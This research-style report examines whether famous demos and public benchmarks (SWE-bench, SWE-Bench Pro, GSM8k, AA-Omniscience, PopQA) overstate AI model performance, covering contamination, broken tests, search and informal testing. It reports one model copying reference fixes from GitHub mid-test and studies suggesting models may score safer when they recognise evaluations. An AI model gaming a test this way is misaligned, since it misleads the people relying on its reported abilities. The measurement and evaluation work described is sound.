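Correctly counting the r's in "strawberry" doesn't show that a model can count letters in other text. Malek and colleagues asked seven models to count one character in a short paragraph and allowed five attempts at each. OpenAI's o1 succeeded every time, but none of the other six succeeded on more than 30% of the paragraphs. All seven could nearly always count how often a particular word appeared. These models are now old, and the study doesn't show whether any developer trained a model specifically on "strawberry", although adding a few examples to the training data would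 be easy.

The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking them to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, an image format in which the model has to write code for every shape. The test is now so well known that people suspect developers of training models for it. According to a post on kuber.studio, developers can easily optimise for any famous demonstration that never changes, but the post offers no direct evidence that they have done so for the pelican.

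Developers know about the test. When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro, it advertised better SVG animation, and its Gemini lead, Jeff Dean, posted a video with a pelican on a bicycle, as Willison noted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The video also showed a frog on a penny-farthing and a giraffe in a tiny car. OpenAI included a cycling pelican in a video for developers, which Willison spotted in *Introducing GPT-6 Astra for developers* (2026). These videos show that companies use the pelican in their publicity, but not that they train on it. An OpenAI employee has denied that the company optimises for SVG art.

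Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argues that altered variants of the drawing task would make cheating easy to detect, because a model trained to draw a pelican riding a bicycle would do noticeably worse on other animals and vehicles.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran such a test on a larger scale. Seven models drew eight animals on six kinds of vehicle, three times each, producing 1,008 pictures. Another model rated each picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

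A pelican on a bicycle may be hard to draw, so Castillo also adjusted for the difficulty of each combination. After that adjustment, chance could explain any advantage a model had on the famous picture over what its other drawings predicted. The largest advantage was 0.35 points, for GLM-5.2. The uncertainty was about 0.6 points either way, so the test could easily have missed a modest boost.

The test could also have missed training that all the developers did, because it compared each model's advantage on the pelican with the average across the seven. If every developer had trained on pelicans to the same extent, the improvement would have looked like a sign that the picture was easy to draw. The low overall ranking is some evidence against a large shared boost, but not against a small one.

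The test also could not detect training on SVG drawings in general, which would improve every combination. Such training would help people who need drawings, but anyone using the pelican to judge how well a model handles other work would overestimate the model.

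## Do public benchmarks overstate performance for the same reason?

Public benchmarks overstate performance partly for the same reason. A published test can become a famous example like the cowboy riddle, because later models train on its questions, its answers and the material it came from. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model the company probed could reproduce fixes or task details from that programming benchmark. But other faults besides leaks distort scores, and some make models look worse than they are. The strongest models of 2024 also did about as well on a newly written version of a popular maths test as on the original.

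### How a test gets into training data

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of repair tasks from public software projects. Each task starts from a fault that someone reported on the code-sharing site GitHub and that the project's programmers later fixed. Their fix serves as the reference solution. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, then writes its own fix. It passes if the repaired program passes a set of hidden tests.

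All of this material was on the web before the benchmark existed, and much of it belongs to famous projects. Of the 2,294 tasks, 850 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and 386 from SymPy, an algebra program, so two projects account for more than half (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*).

A public benchmark can influence training in several ways. One is exact leakage, where a question and its answer both end up in the training text.

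Training data can also include material that helps a model answer a benchmark question without including the question itself. One Django task has hidden tests that require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that the setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concludes that the model had learned this from Django's release notes.

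Developers can also tune a model to a test's style. They may collect training exercises that resemble the test, or train several versions and keep the one that scores best. The score then rises even if the model never sees a test question.

### Could models recite the fixes?

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI investigated why it wasn't rising faster.

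The company looked for memorized answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and try different prompts over 15 turns. One model rated how much task-specific detail the replies contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash described the fault and gave the exact correction. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted verbatim a programmer's comment from the changed code.

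The published example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing. The model was given the hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, which nearly gives away the fix. GPT-5.2 also added a check for a missing password, as the original programmers had, but a careful programmer might do that anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks the models remembered, so its examples show that leaks occurred but not how much they raised scores.

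### Tests that reject correct fixes

Faulty tests can lower a benchmark score even when leaked answers raise it. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. It found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked extra features. In one SymPy task, the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

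If nobody could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score on all 500 would be 83.6%. This is a rough ceiling, since some of the 82 may be extremely hard rather than impossible. The audit also focused on tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect fixes.

Leaks also help a model more when the tests are unfair. A model that remembers a function name missing from the task description can pass a test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI first suspected a leak partly because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

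### Revealing a task piece by piece

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how many SWE-bench Verified tasks models remember. Human experts split each fault description into small pieces and ordered them from vague to specific. A model first saw only the task's identifier and a few vague pieces, with no access to the project's code. The experts revealed more pieces each round and checked the model's reply against the real solution for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt.

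Every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks. These signs ranged from the name of an affected file to the logic of the repair. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled specific content from the fix or its tests.

The 65% figure probably includes many good guesses. Someone who knows Django well could often tell from a vague complaint which file to look in. In a 2025 study by Liang and others, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models named the right file in up to 76% of benchmark cases, but also in up to 53% of cases from outside projects. Specific lines of a fix are harder to guess than a file name, so the 18% figure is better evidence of memory, although a very short fix leaves little room for variation.

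### Disguising a familiar project

Chen and colleagues also tested how much familiarity helps. They gave models the same tasks in disguised projects, where a translation program renamed files, functions and other parts. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the fault descriptions, reordered the code within files and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it did.

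| Tasks solved | Original project | New names only | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

(Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.)

The new names caused most of the drop. Rewording the fault description did not change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by two points. The models therefore seem to have benefited more from knowing the project than from remembering the wording of the question. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps in the original project and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same fix both times.

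A disguise might also make any code harder to work with. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. With so few solved, chance could easily hide a drop of about a quarter, like the one on SWE-bench Verified, because that would be only four or five tasks. The number of steps is stronger evidence. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's steps by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks.

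The original score may still be a fair guide for a programmer who works on Django, but a firm that wants help with its own private stock-control software should probably expect performance closer to the disguised score.

### What happened to the replacement?

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, tried to prevent leaks by using code that AI developers were less likely to train on. They published 731 tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, which they hoped would deter AI companies because they generally require people who distribute adapted versions to share them on the same terms. They kept secret another 858 tasks from similar projects, and took 276 more from private code they bought from startups.

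The tasks are also harder. The average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed. Scale AI, which built the harder benchmark, reported that the best models solved about 23% of its public tasks when it came out in September 2025, compared with over 70% of SWE-bench Verified.

On the startups' private code, GPT-5's score fell from 23.1% to 14.9% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 17.8%. Leaks could explain part of the drop, but the private code may also be harder. The 858 secret tasks would make a better comparison because they closely resemble the public ones, but Deng and colleagues reserved them for later checks and reported no scores on them.

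OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models are only part of the reason, since test conditions alone can make a large difference. Deng and colleagues report 41.8% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, far above Scale AI's launch figure for GPT-5.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. Some task descriptions were incomplete or misleading. The engineers who reviewed the tasks considered 34.1% of them broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the fault they named most often was lenient tests.

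The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks to be sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks making up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Lenient tests can account for only 9.4%, so the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or poor descriptions. It may have guessed the missing details or had access to the answer.

Some models could look up the answers during the test. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a leading model copied reference fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 equal about 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark. Downloading an answer during a test is different from remembering it, but it inflates the score in the same way, because a programmer with a new fault has no finished fix to copy.

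Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks, discarded 89 and cut the models off from the internet. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. Many of the earlier failures may therefore have been caused by faulty tasks rather than a lack of skill. However, the models could still have memorized solutions, because the tasks come from the same public projects.

### How can outsiders detect a leak?

Developers can search their training data for text from a benchmark, though a simple search misses reworded copies. Outsiders usually have to infer from a model's behavior whether its training data included the benchmark.

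Researchers can check whether a model reproduces the test material. *E2E-SWE* (2026) had models write entire programs from a specification, then checked the results for runs of 12 code fragments that matched the public originals. For Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, more than half of these runs matched the original on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models had no such tasks. Common programming phrases would have produced matches for all the models, so the three Claude models had probably memorized some of the code. The other models may still have learned from the originals without repeating them word for word.

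A related method shows a model the original text among altered copies and checks which one it finds most probable. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tried this with descriptions of places. GPT-6 Luna favoured the original for 47.2% of the published descriptions, compared with 25% expected by chance. It favoured the unaltered text equally often for descriptions that nobody had published, so it was probably responding to the style of the text rather than remembering it.

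Another approach is to compare accuracy on questions from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. If accuracy drops after the cutoff, the older questions may have leaked into that text. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found that this signal depends heavily on how the questions are written. They used maths and physics papers posted online over 26 months. When they blanked out words in the papers' abstracts, three models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse on papers from after their cutoffs. But when they had a model write multi-step problems from papers in the same collection, accuracy rose by about two points on average after the cutoff.

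They got a similar result with LiveCodeBench, a programming test known for a drop in scores after the training cutoff. The clear drop disappeared when a model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that the source material was absent from training. It may only mean that the new wording kept the models from using memorized material, which would make the reworded test a fairer measure of skill.

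### Writing a new version of an old test

The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. People wrote all 1,205 problems in the new set, GSM1k, without help from a language model.

The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard. Annotators trying to pick out the one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. The new set may therefore be slightly easier, in which case the comparison would understate any advantage on the old set.

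Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Even models with a clear drop could do real arithmetic. Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models reason well enough to solve such problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data.

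Leaked test questions did not fully explain the gaps. Models that assigned a higher probability to the old test's text tended to have larger gaps, but the link was only moderate (rank correlation 0.36). The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8k problems, yet these models showed almost no gap. Another model had a large gap but showed little sign of having been trained on the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training method indirectly exposed it to the right kind of reasoning steps.

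A parallel test copies the style of the original, so a model that developers have tuned to short school problems with whole-number answers will do well on both. GSM1k could show that models hadn't merely memorized GSM8k, but not how they would handle a messy calculation from a real invoice.

Keeping part of a test secret takes less work than writing a second one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical safety, makes 30% of its cases public and keeps 70% private. To see what cheating would look like, its creators gave one system the public cases with their answers and trained another on them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones.

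In *GIM* (2026), by contrast, public and private questions gave almost the same ability estimates for 47 model configurations (correlation about 0.97). This is a good sign for that benchmark, but the test dates from May 2026, so its questions have had little time to enter training data.

### Do leaks change which model comes first?

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 public models on the original questions of four benchmarks and again on reworded versions. The two rankings were nearly identical, and no model moved more than three places.

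The method could detect serious leaks. Xiao and Cheng also applied it to models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, and found an average advantage of about 19 points on the original wording. But the method failed when the leaked text was the reworded version. Rewording can make questions harder for every model. On one benchmark, even models that had not been trained on the test questions scored about 21 points lower on the reworded ones.

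The purchasing manager can use a stable ranking to choose the best model, but not to estimate how often the system will be right. The 47 models are also old, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5. The uneven copying in *E2E-SWE* suggests that leaks could now help some models more than others.

### Do models behave better on published safety questions?

Researchers also publish tests of whether models refuse harmful requests or treat groups of people fairly. Models that have learned the expected answers may look safer than they are. Few studies have compared models' performance on published questions with their performance on new equivalents, and the results conflict.

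*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) found, as expected, that its updated safety prompts were harder on average than those published in 2024, and that scores fell most for models that more readily comply with requests. However, the new prompts may just be better at drawing out bad behaviour. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that safety filters, which are separate programs that screen requests, can also do much worse on new prompts than on published ones, but those prompts differed in style too.

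Henselmans and Libert (2026), in *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots*, found the opposite for some models, which did worse on the published prompt. They took a well-known scenario that pressures a model to trade on inside information, wrote 200 versions with the same meaning, and ran each one 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time. Llama 3.3 broke the rule in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt but in only 1% with much shorter versions.

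Henselmans and Libert suggest that the published wording itself triggers the bad behaviour. But Llama 3.3 also misbehaved more often on new versions of about the same length, so the scenario's length or detail may matter more than its fame. The study used only one scenario, so it can't show how common the effect is.

No one seems to have directly measured whether public bias tests overstate performance. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that models could repeat memorized "safe" answers to public questions. It argues that this did not drive its own results, because models still showed bias on a well-known public test when the neutral answer option was removed.

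Models may score as safer without having seen any test questions. In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), Deckenbach, Puerto, Geiping and Abdelnabi trained three models on invented documents describing typical features of safety tests, such as harmful requests and moral dilemmas. On a test of harmful tasks, the refusal rate rose from 10% to 31% for Nemotron and from 8% to 23% for Qwen3, but fell from 50% to 43% for GLM.

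Qwen3 did not improve after training on random web pages, so extra training alone can't explain its result. The models might have learned to recognise tests, or the documents might have made them more cautious in general. Comparing their behaviour in ordinary use would help distinguish between these explanations, but the researchers measured safety only on benchmarks.

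## Do web search, longer reasoning and larger models close the gap?

Web search, longer reasoning and larger models narrow the gap but don't close it. On a test of expert facts, the best accuracy rose from 39% in November 2025 to 68% within about a year, and some models now answer "I don't know" much more often. Web search helps most with obscure subjects, although search tools also find less about them. A question about a famous person won't show whether the search tool works.

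There is a good case that the problem is fading. Many of the worst results come from older models that had to answer from memory. The strongest models have stored nearly all the facts researchers tested from little-read Wikipedia pages, and reasoning before answering narrows the gap in recall between obscure and famous facts. A model that still can't produce a fact can decline to answer or search the web, where one good page is enough, even if the model would have needed many mentions to learn the fact in training. If all this worked reliably, the purchasing manager could test her chatbot on Marie Curie and get a fair idea of how it would handle a valve maker.

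### Did larger models help with obscure facts?

At first, larger models mostly got better at famous subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects with widely varying Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with six billion parameters scored 15% and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The correlation between popularity and accuracy rose from about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to about 0.4 for GPT-3, so the larger model had the wider gap.

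A model that already answers nearly every question about famous subjects correctly has little room to improve except on less famous ones. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, GPT-5 was nearly as accurate on obscure subjects (0.50 to 0.63) as a Llama model was on popular ones (0.53 to 0.72).

### Six thousand expert questions

The clearest sign of recent progress comes from AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. A program built on GPT-5 wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts. To answer one of them, a model must give the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

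The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

- accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions that the model didn't answer correctly
- index = 100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

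Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%, and its index is 50.

| Best score | November 2025 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| Index | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Hallucination rate | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

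At launch, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The newer scores come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision in which Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates progress.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the most knowledgeable model but not the most cautious. Its accuracy of 68% and index of 46 imply that it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's scores imply about 59% correct answers and only 5% wrong ones. The purchasing manager might well prefer Carbon, which would give her colleagues nine fewer correct answers per hundred questions but 17 fewer wrong ones.

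Some older models rarely declined to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. GPT-4o answered 38% correctly and 61% wrongly, and declined 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35%. The scores were low partly because the question writers kept only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong.

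AA-Omniscience doesn't directly measure the gap between famous and obscure subjects, because it has no matching set of easy questions about famous ones. Some of its questions are about obscure details of very famous subjects, such as the error that a particular command causes in the programming language JavaScript. If the best models of both years could answer nearly every simple question about celebrities, the gap between their scores on those questions and on the expert questions has fallen from about 60 points to about 30. But the expert facts all come from authoritative publications, many of them American or British, which are unlikely to mention who owns a small Slovenian company.

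Leaked questions don't seem to explain the progress. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, the index averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

### Two versions of one fact

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know both versions of a disputed fact. They looked for contradictions among web pages that a standard quality filter removes from training data, and kept a dispute only if independent sources supported both versions. Their benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 closed-book questions. They prompted models to give every version they recalled.

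The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both versions for 52.4% of the questions, one version for 45.3%, and neither for only 2.4%. That is a very good result for facts found on discarded web pages.

The 52.4% doesn't measure accuracy on obscure subjects, because many of the questions are about facts from famous people's lives, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth or Marilyn Monroe's date of death. The obscure part is the less common version of the answer, and leaving it out can be good judgement. For example, sources give either 78 or 80 votes in favour at the first reading of New Zealand's marriage bill because the count was corrected. A model that gave only the corrected figure would get partial credit.

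The results support the idea that repetition matters. Pan and colleagues counted the documents supporting each version in a public web collection. When the less common version had one standard deviation more support, models gave both versions 15 percentage points more often. More support for the common version made complete failure less likely but didn't help models recall the less common one.

The type of subject mattered too. Averaged over all 32 models, replies gave both versions for 39% of questions about people, organisations and events, but for only 6% of those about consumer products and services, where nearly a third of replies failed completely. Small models pull these averages down, but the manager's questions about suppliers are probably more like the product and service questions.

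### When does longer reasoning help?

On ElephantBench, turning on reasoning raised the share of complete answers by 14 points for GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. One of these models gave both dates for Monroe's death without reasoning. After reasoning, it gave only one and wrongly claimed that no reputable source reports another.

*CommonWhy* (2026), which tests everyday reasoning about causes, provides the best evidence that a reasoning model can nearly eliminate the gap. Its questions about well-known and lesser-known subjects use the same patterns of reasoning, so only the subjects' popularity differs. OpenAI's o3 scored 68.5% on the well-known half and 67.9% on the lesser-known half.

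All the systems tested did at least slightly worse on lesser-known subjects than on famous ones, and false details were more of a problem even in answers that reached the right conclusion. When a question depends mostly on general reasoning, systems may therefore reach the right conclusion almost as often for lesser-known subjects, but their supporting facts are still less reliable, because general reasoning can't supply specific facts such as who owns a particular company.

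### What does a search tool add?

A search tool finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The model no longer has to remember the fact it needs, but the tool must find the right passage and the model must read it correctly.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* found that a model with 2.7 billion parameters, given a single paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia, beat GPT-3 answering from memory on the least popular subjects. Search didn't always help, though. Giving GPT-3 the same kind of tool corrected 17% of its answers but made another 10% wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where search corrected GPT-3, but in only 14% of those where it introduced an error.

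Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several search tools in *RPDR*, named after the tool they built. These are GPT-3.5's results on PopQA:

| Search tool | Accuracy on rare subjects | Accuracy on well-known subjects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 50.3% | 28 |
| Contriever, which compares meanings | 29.7% | 52.7% | 23 |
| BM25, which matches words | 30.5% | 42.6% | 12 |
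| RPDR, trained on rare subjects | 41.4% | 52.1% | 11 |

The best tool, RPDR, nearly doubled accuracy on rare subjects but added only two points on well-known ones. BM25 also helped considerably on rare subjects but lowered accuracy on well-known ones. A tester who tried only well-known subjects would conclude that RPDR was barely useful and that BM25 was harmful.

Search adds another reason to distrust famous examples, because a chatbot that remembers the capital of Australia will get it right even if its search tool is broken. Some systems are designed not to search for famous subjects at all. *When Not to Trust Language Models* proposed a system that searches only for subjects below a popularity threshold, which halved the cost of using GPT-3. Questions about Marie Curie would never test that system's search.

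### Search tools also do worse on obscure subjects

In its top ten results, Contriever found a passage containing the answer for 80% of the well-known subjects but only 52% of the rare ones. It turns questions and passages into lists of numbers and retrieves the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. This works poorly for names that were rare in its training data. When asked where Pope John XIX was born, it returned a passage about John X of Antioch, a patriarch born in Syria in 1955. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) likewise concludes that adding search isn't enough to close the gap, because search tools also have difficulty with rare subjects.

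Zhang and colleagues reduced this weakness by training their tool on tens of thousands of extra questions about rare subjects. Those questions closely resembled PopQA's, so the tool might do less well on questions people ask in their own words. GPT-3.5 is also old, and a current model would probably use the same passages better.

### What if two subjects share a name?

Some errors on obscure subjects come from ambiguous questions. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that between 8% and 30% of the long-tail questions in older tests, including PopQA, used a name shared by more than one subject. Specifying the intended subject raised accuracy by up to 24.7%, and systems with a search tool benefited much more than models without one.

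One such question is who created *Finale*, which could be an album or a song. The answer key accepts only the musician Madeon, so a model that correctly names the creator of the other work gets no credit. Older studies therefore somewhat understate how well models do on obscure subjects.

Shared names cause trouble in real use too. A colleague who asks about a supplier by its short name may not know that another firm shares it, and the search may return the better-known firm. Retrieving more passages didn't improve accuracy in Xion and colleagues' test, but systems given exactly the right information did very well. Adding the supplier's town or registration number to the question should help more than a longer search.

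### Recent tests of systems with search

The most useful test would give current assistants live web search and compare their accuracy on famous and obscure subjects. No such test seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several studies come close.

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about pictures by searching Wikipedia and its sister database, Wikidata. Accuracy was 74% for subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month and 41% for those with fewer than 100. Of 1,200 failures, 26% involved a subject missing from the searched collection, and 12% involved a subject that was in the collection but that the search tool didn't find. In another 8%, the model had the right passage but gave a wrong answer.

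The study attributes the gap to the Wikipedia collection because a rival system had a similar gap. This is weak evidence, because both systems could share other faults and most of the failures had other causes. Live web search covers far more than Wikipedia, so fewer subjects should be missing.

Supplying background text doesn't remove the effect of popularity either. In *From Facts to Folklore* (2025), models answered questions about Bengali terms more accurately when given some context, but they still generally did better on popular terms.

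Reasoning seems to make search more useful. Pengpun and colleagues also gave models a Wikipedia search tool for their task of matching names to articles. Models that didn't reason first searched more and found the right article more often than models that did, but they also chose the wrong answer more often. A reasoning model did about as well overall as a larger model that answered directly, but it was 5% to 7% more accurate on rare subjects, an advantage that the overall score alone wouldn't show.

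Systems that can search the web vary widely in how well they do it. In *LiveNewsBench* (2026), the accuracy of search-equipped models on recent news ranged from 11% to 90%. Allowing seven searches instead of one raised every model's accuracy, by 4 to 64.5 points. The test didn't separate famous subjects from obscure ones.

When a user asks for a list, the answer may also be incomplete. In *DeepSearchQA* (2026), Google's Gemini Deep Research agent scored 82% when partly correct lists earned credit, but only 66% of its lists were fully correct. Agents sometimes found most of the items but missed the obscure ones, and sometimes kept going and added false ones. If the manager asked for every European maker of a certain valve, seeing the large firms on the list would be weak evidence that it included all the small ones.

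### Which systems remain exposed?

Systems that answer from memory are the most exposed, especially small models that run on a phone or offline. On ElephantBench, the smallest Qwen3.5 model failed completely on 81% of the questions and the largest on 8.5%. A firm that turns off web search to save money or protect confidential information takes the same kind of risk, though a smaller one if the model is large.

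A system with search can still answer from memory when it shouldn't. Jackson and colleagues warn that models with a poor sense of what they know may ignore their tools when they need them. A half-familiar supplier's name can override a model's default refusal. It might also stop the model from searching, but nobody seems to have tested this. The model also needs some knowledge to search well. Artificial Analysis' announcement of its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025) gives the example of a model that must know "MCP" means "Model Context Protocol" before it can look it up, and that will search for the wrong thing if it guesses "Multi Client Persistence".

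Search can't supply facts that nobody has published. If the packaging company's only web page is five years old, a search may return the previous owner, and no other page will contradict it. The prices in the firm's own contracts shouldn't be on the web. Connecting the chatbot to an up-to-date supplier database would probably help the manager more than switching to a larger model.

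## How do people try out AI systems, and what do they conclude?

Technical users mostly say that they try AI systems on tasks from their own work, which doesn't fit the idea that testers ask about celebrities. But this evidence comes from one small survey and one set of interviews, and neither measured how famous the testers' cases were. The evidence is better that people draw wrong conclusions from the answers they see. They tend to expect an AI system to be about equally good at everything, and they expect tasks that are easy for people to be easy for the system too.

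### What do technical users say they try?

Itzhak and colleagues surveyed 51 volunteers whom they found through social media sites such as X and Reddit. About 82% said they had vibe-tested a model, or tried it out informally. The survey also asked what they typically do in such a test, and they could choose several answers:

| Typical step | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Try tasks from their own work | 73.5% |
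| Compare replies from different models | 65.3% |
| Check tone, style or personality | 49.0% |
| Give deliberately vague instructions | 44.9% |
| Use a small set of personal test prompts | 38.8% |
| Repeat a prompt to see whether the reply changes | 38.8% |

Only 18.4% of respondents had a "golden prompt", a test they always used to judge a new model quickly, and about half improvised their tests. A golden prompt could be a famous example, such as a well-known riddle or Willison's pelican on a bicycle, or something ordinary, such as an awkward spreadsheet from the tester's office. Itzhak and colleagues withheld the prompts to protect respondents' privacy, so outsiders can't tell which kind people used.

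People who test a model on their own work may still be testing it on a famous example. Coding was the most common area for these informal tests, and some respondents may work on projects as well known as Django. Their conclusions could mislead colleagues who write private software.

The respondents were also unusual. Nearly half were AI experts, nearly half had other technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day. Only three were less technical, so the survey provides almost no evidence about testers like the purchasing manager. People who volunteer for a survey about testing AI may also test more carefully than most.

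Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models, half of them YouTube reviews and the rest Reddit threads, blog posts and news articles. They chose these for variety and concrete detail, so the collection can't show how common any kind of test is. From the survey and the comparisons, they identified seven ways in which testers' prompts differ, including how difficult the task is, how much background the tester supplies and how strict the instructions are. The seven don't include how well known the subject is. Testers may seldom think about it, or they may not mention it.

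The wording of a test can reverse its result. Itzhak and colleagues had a model rewrite standard programming exercises the way four kinds of user might ask for them. Other models then judged the replies from each user's point of view. When the judges took a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons with the original wording and 77% with the beginner's wording. With a neutral rewording, it won 6%.

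This suggests that people who test with their own kind of request can learn something that standard exercises miss. But the comparison mostly measures which reply a user would prefer, because style and clarity decided the result whenever both models solved the exercise or both failed. Human judges also checked a few of the comparisons, but on the personalised prompts they agreed too little to confirm the AI judges' verdicts.

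### How do product teams test?

Companies that build products on language models have stronger reasons to test carefully. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who do this work (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). The interviewees were researchers, designers, software engineers, data scientists and marketing staff, at organisations from tiny startups to Fortune 500 companies. Their products included legal research tools, voice assistants for cars and a system that summarises conversations in hospitals and clinics.

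Twelve of the 19 used vibe checks, and one called them "irreplaceable". Some of these checks were fairly systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, judged whether each reply sounded like a real person speaking, and recorded scores out of ten in a huge spreadsheet. Someone who worked on law-enforcement tools used a first informal trial to decide what to look for, then generated a larger batch of replies for users to rate.

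Vibe checks were usually only a first step. Seventeen participants collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in the subject, and 13 tried automated tests. Some looked at public benchmarks when choosing a model, but found them of little use for judging their own products.

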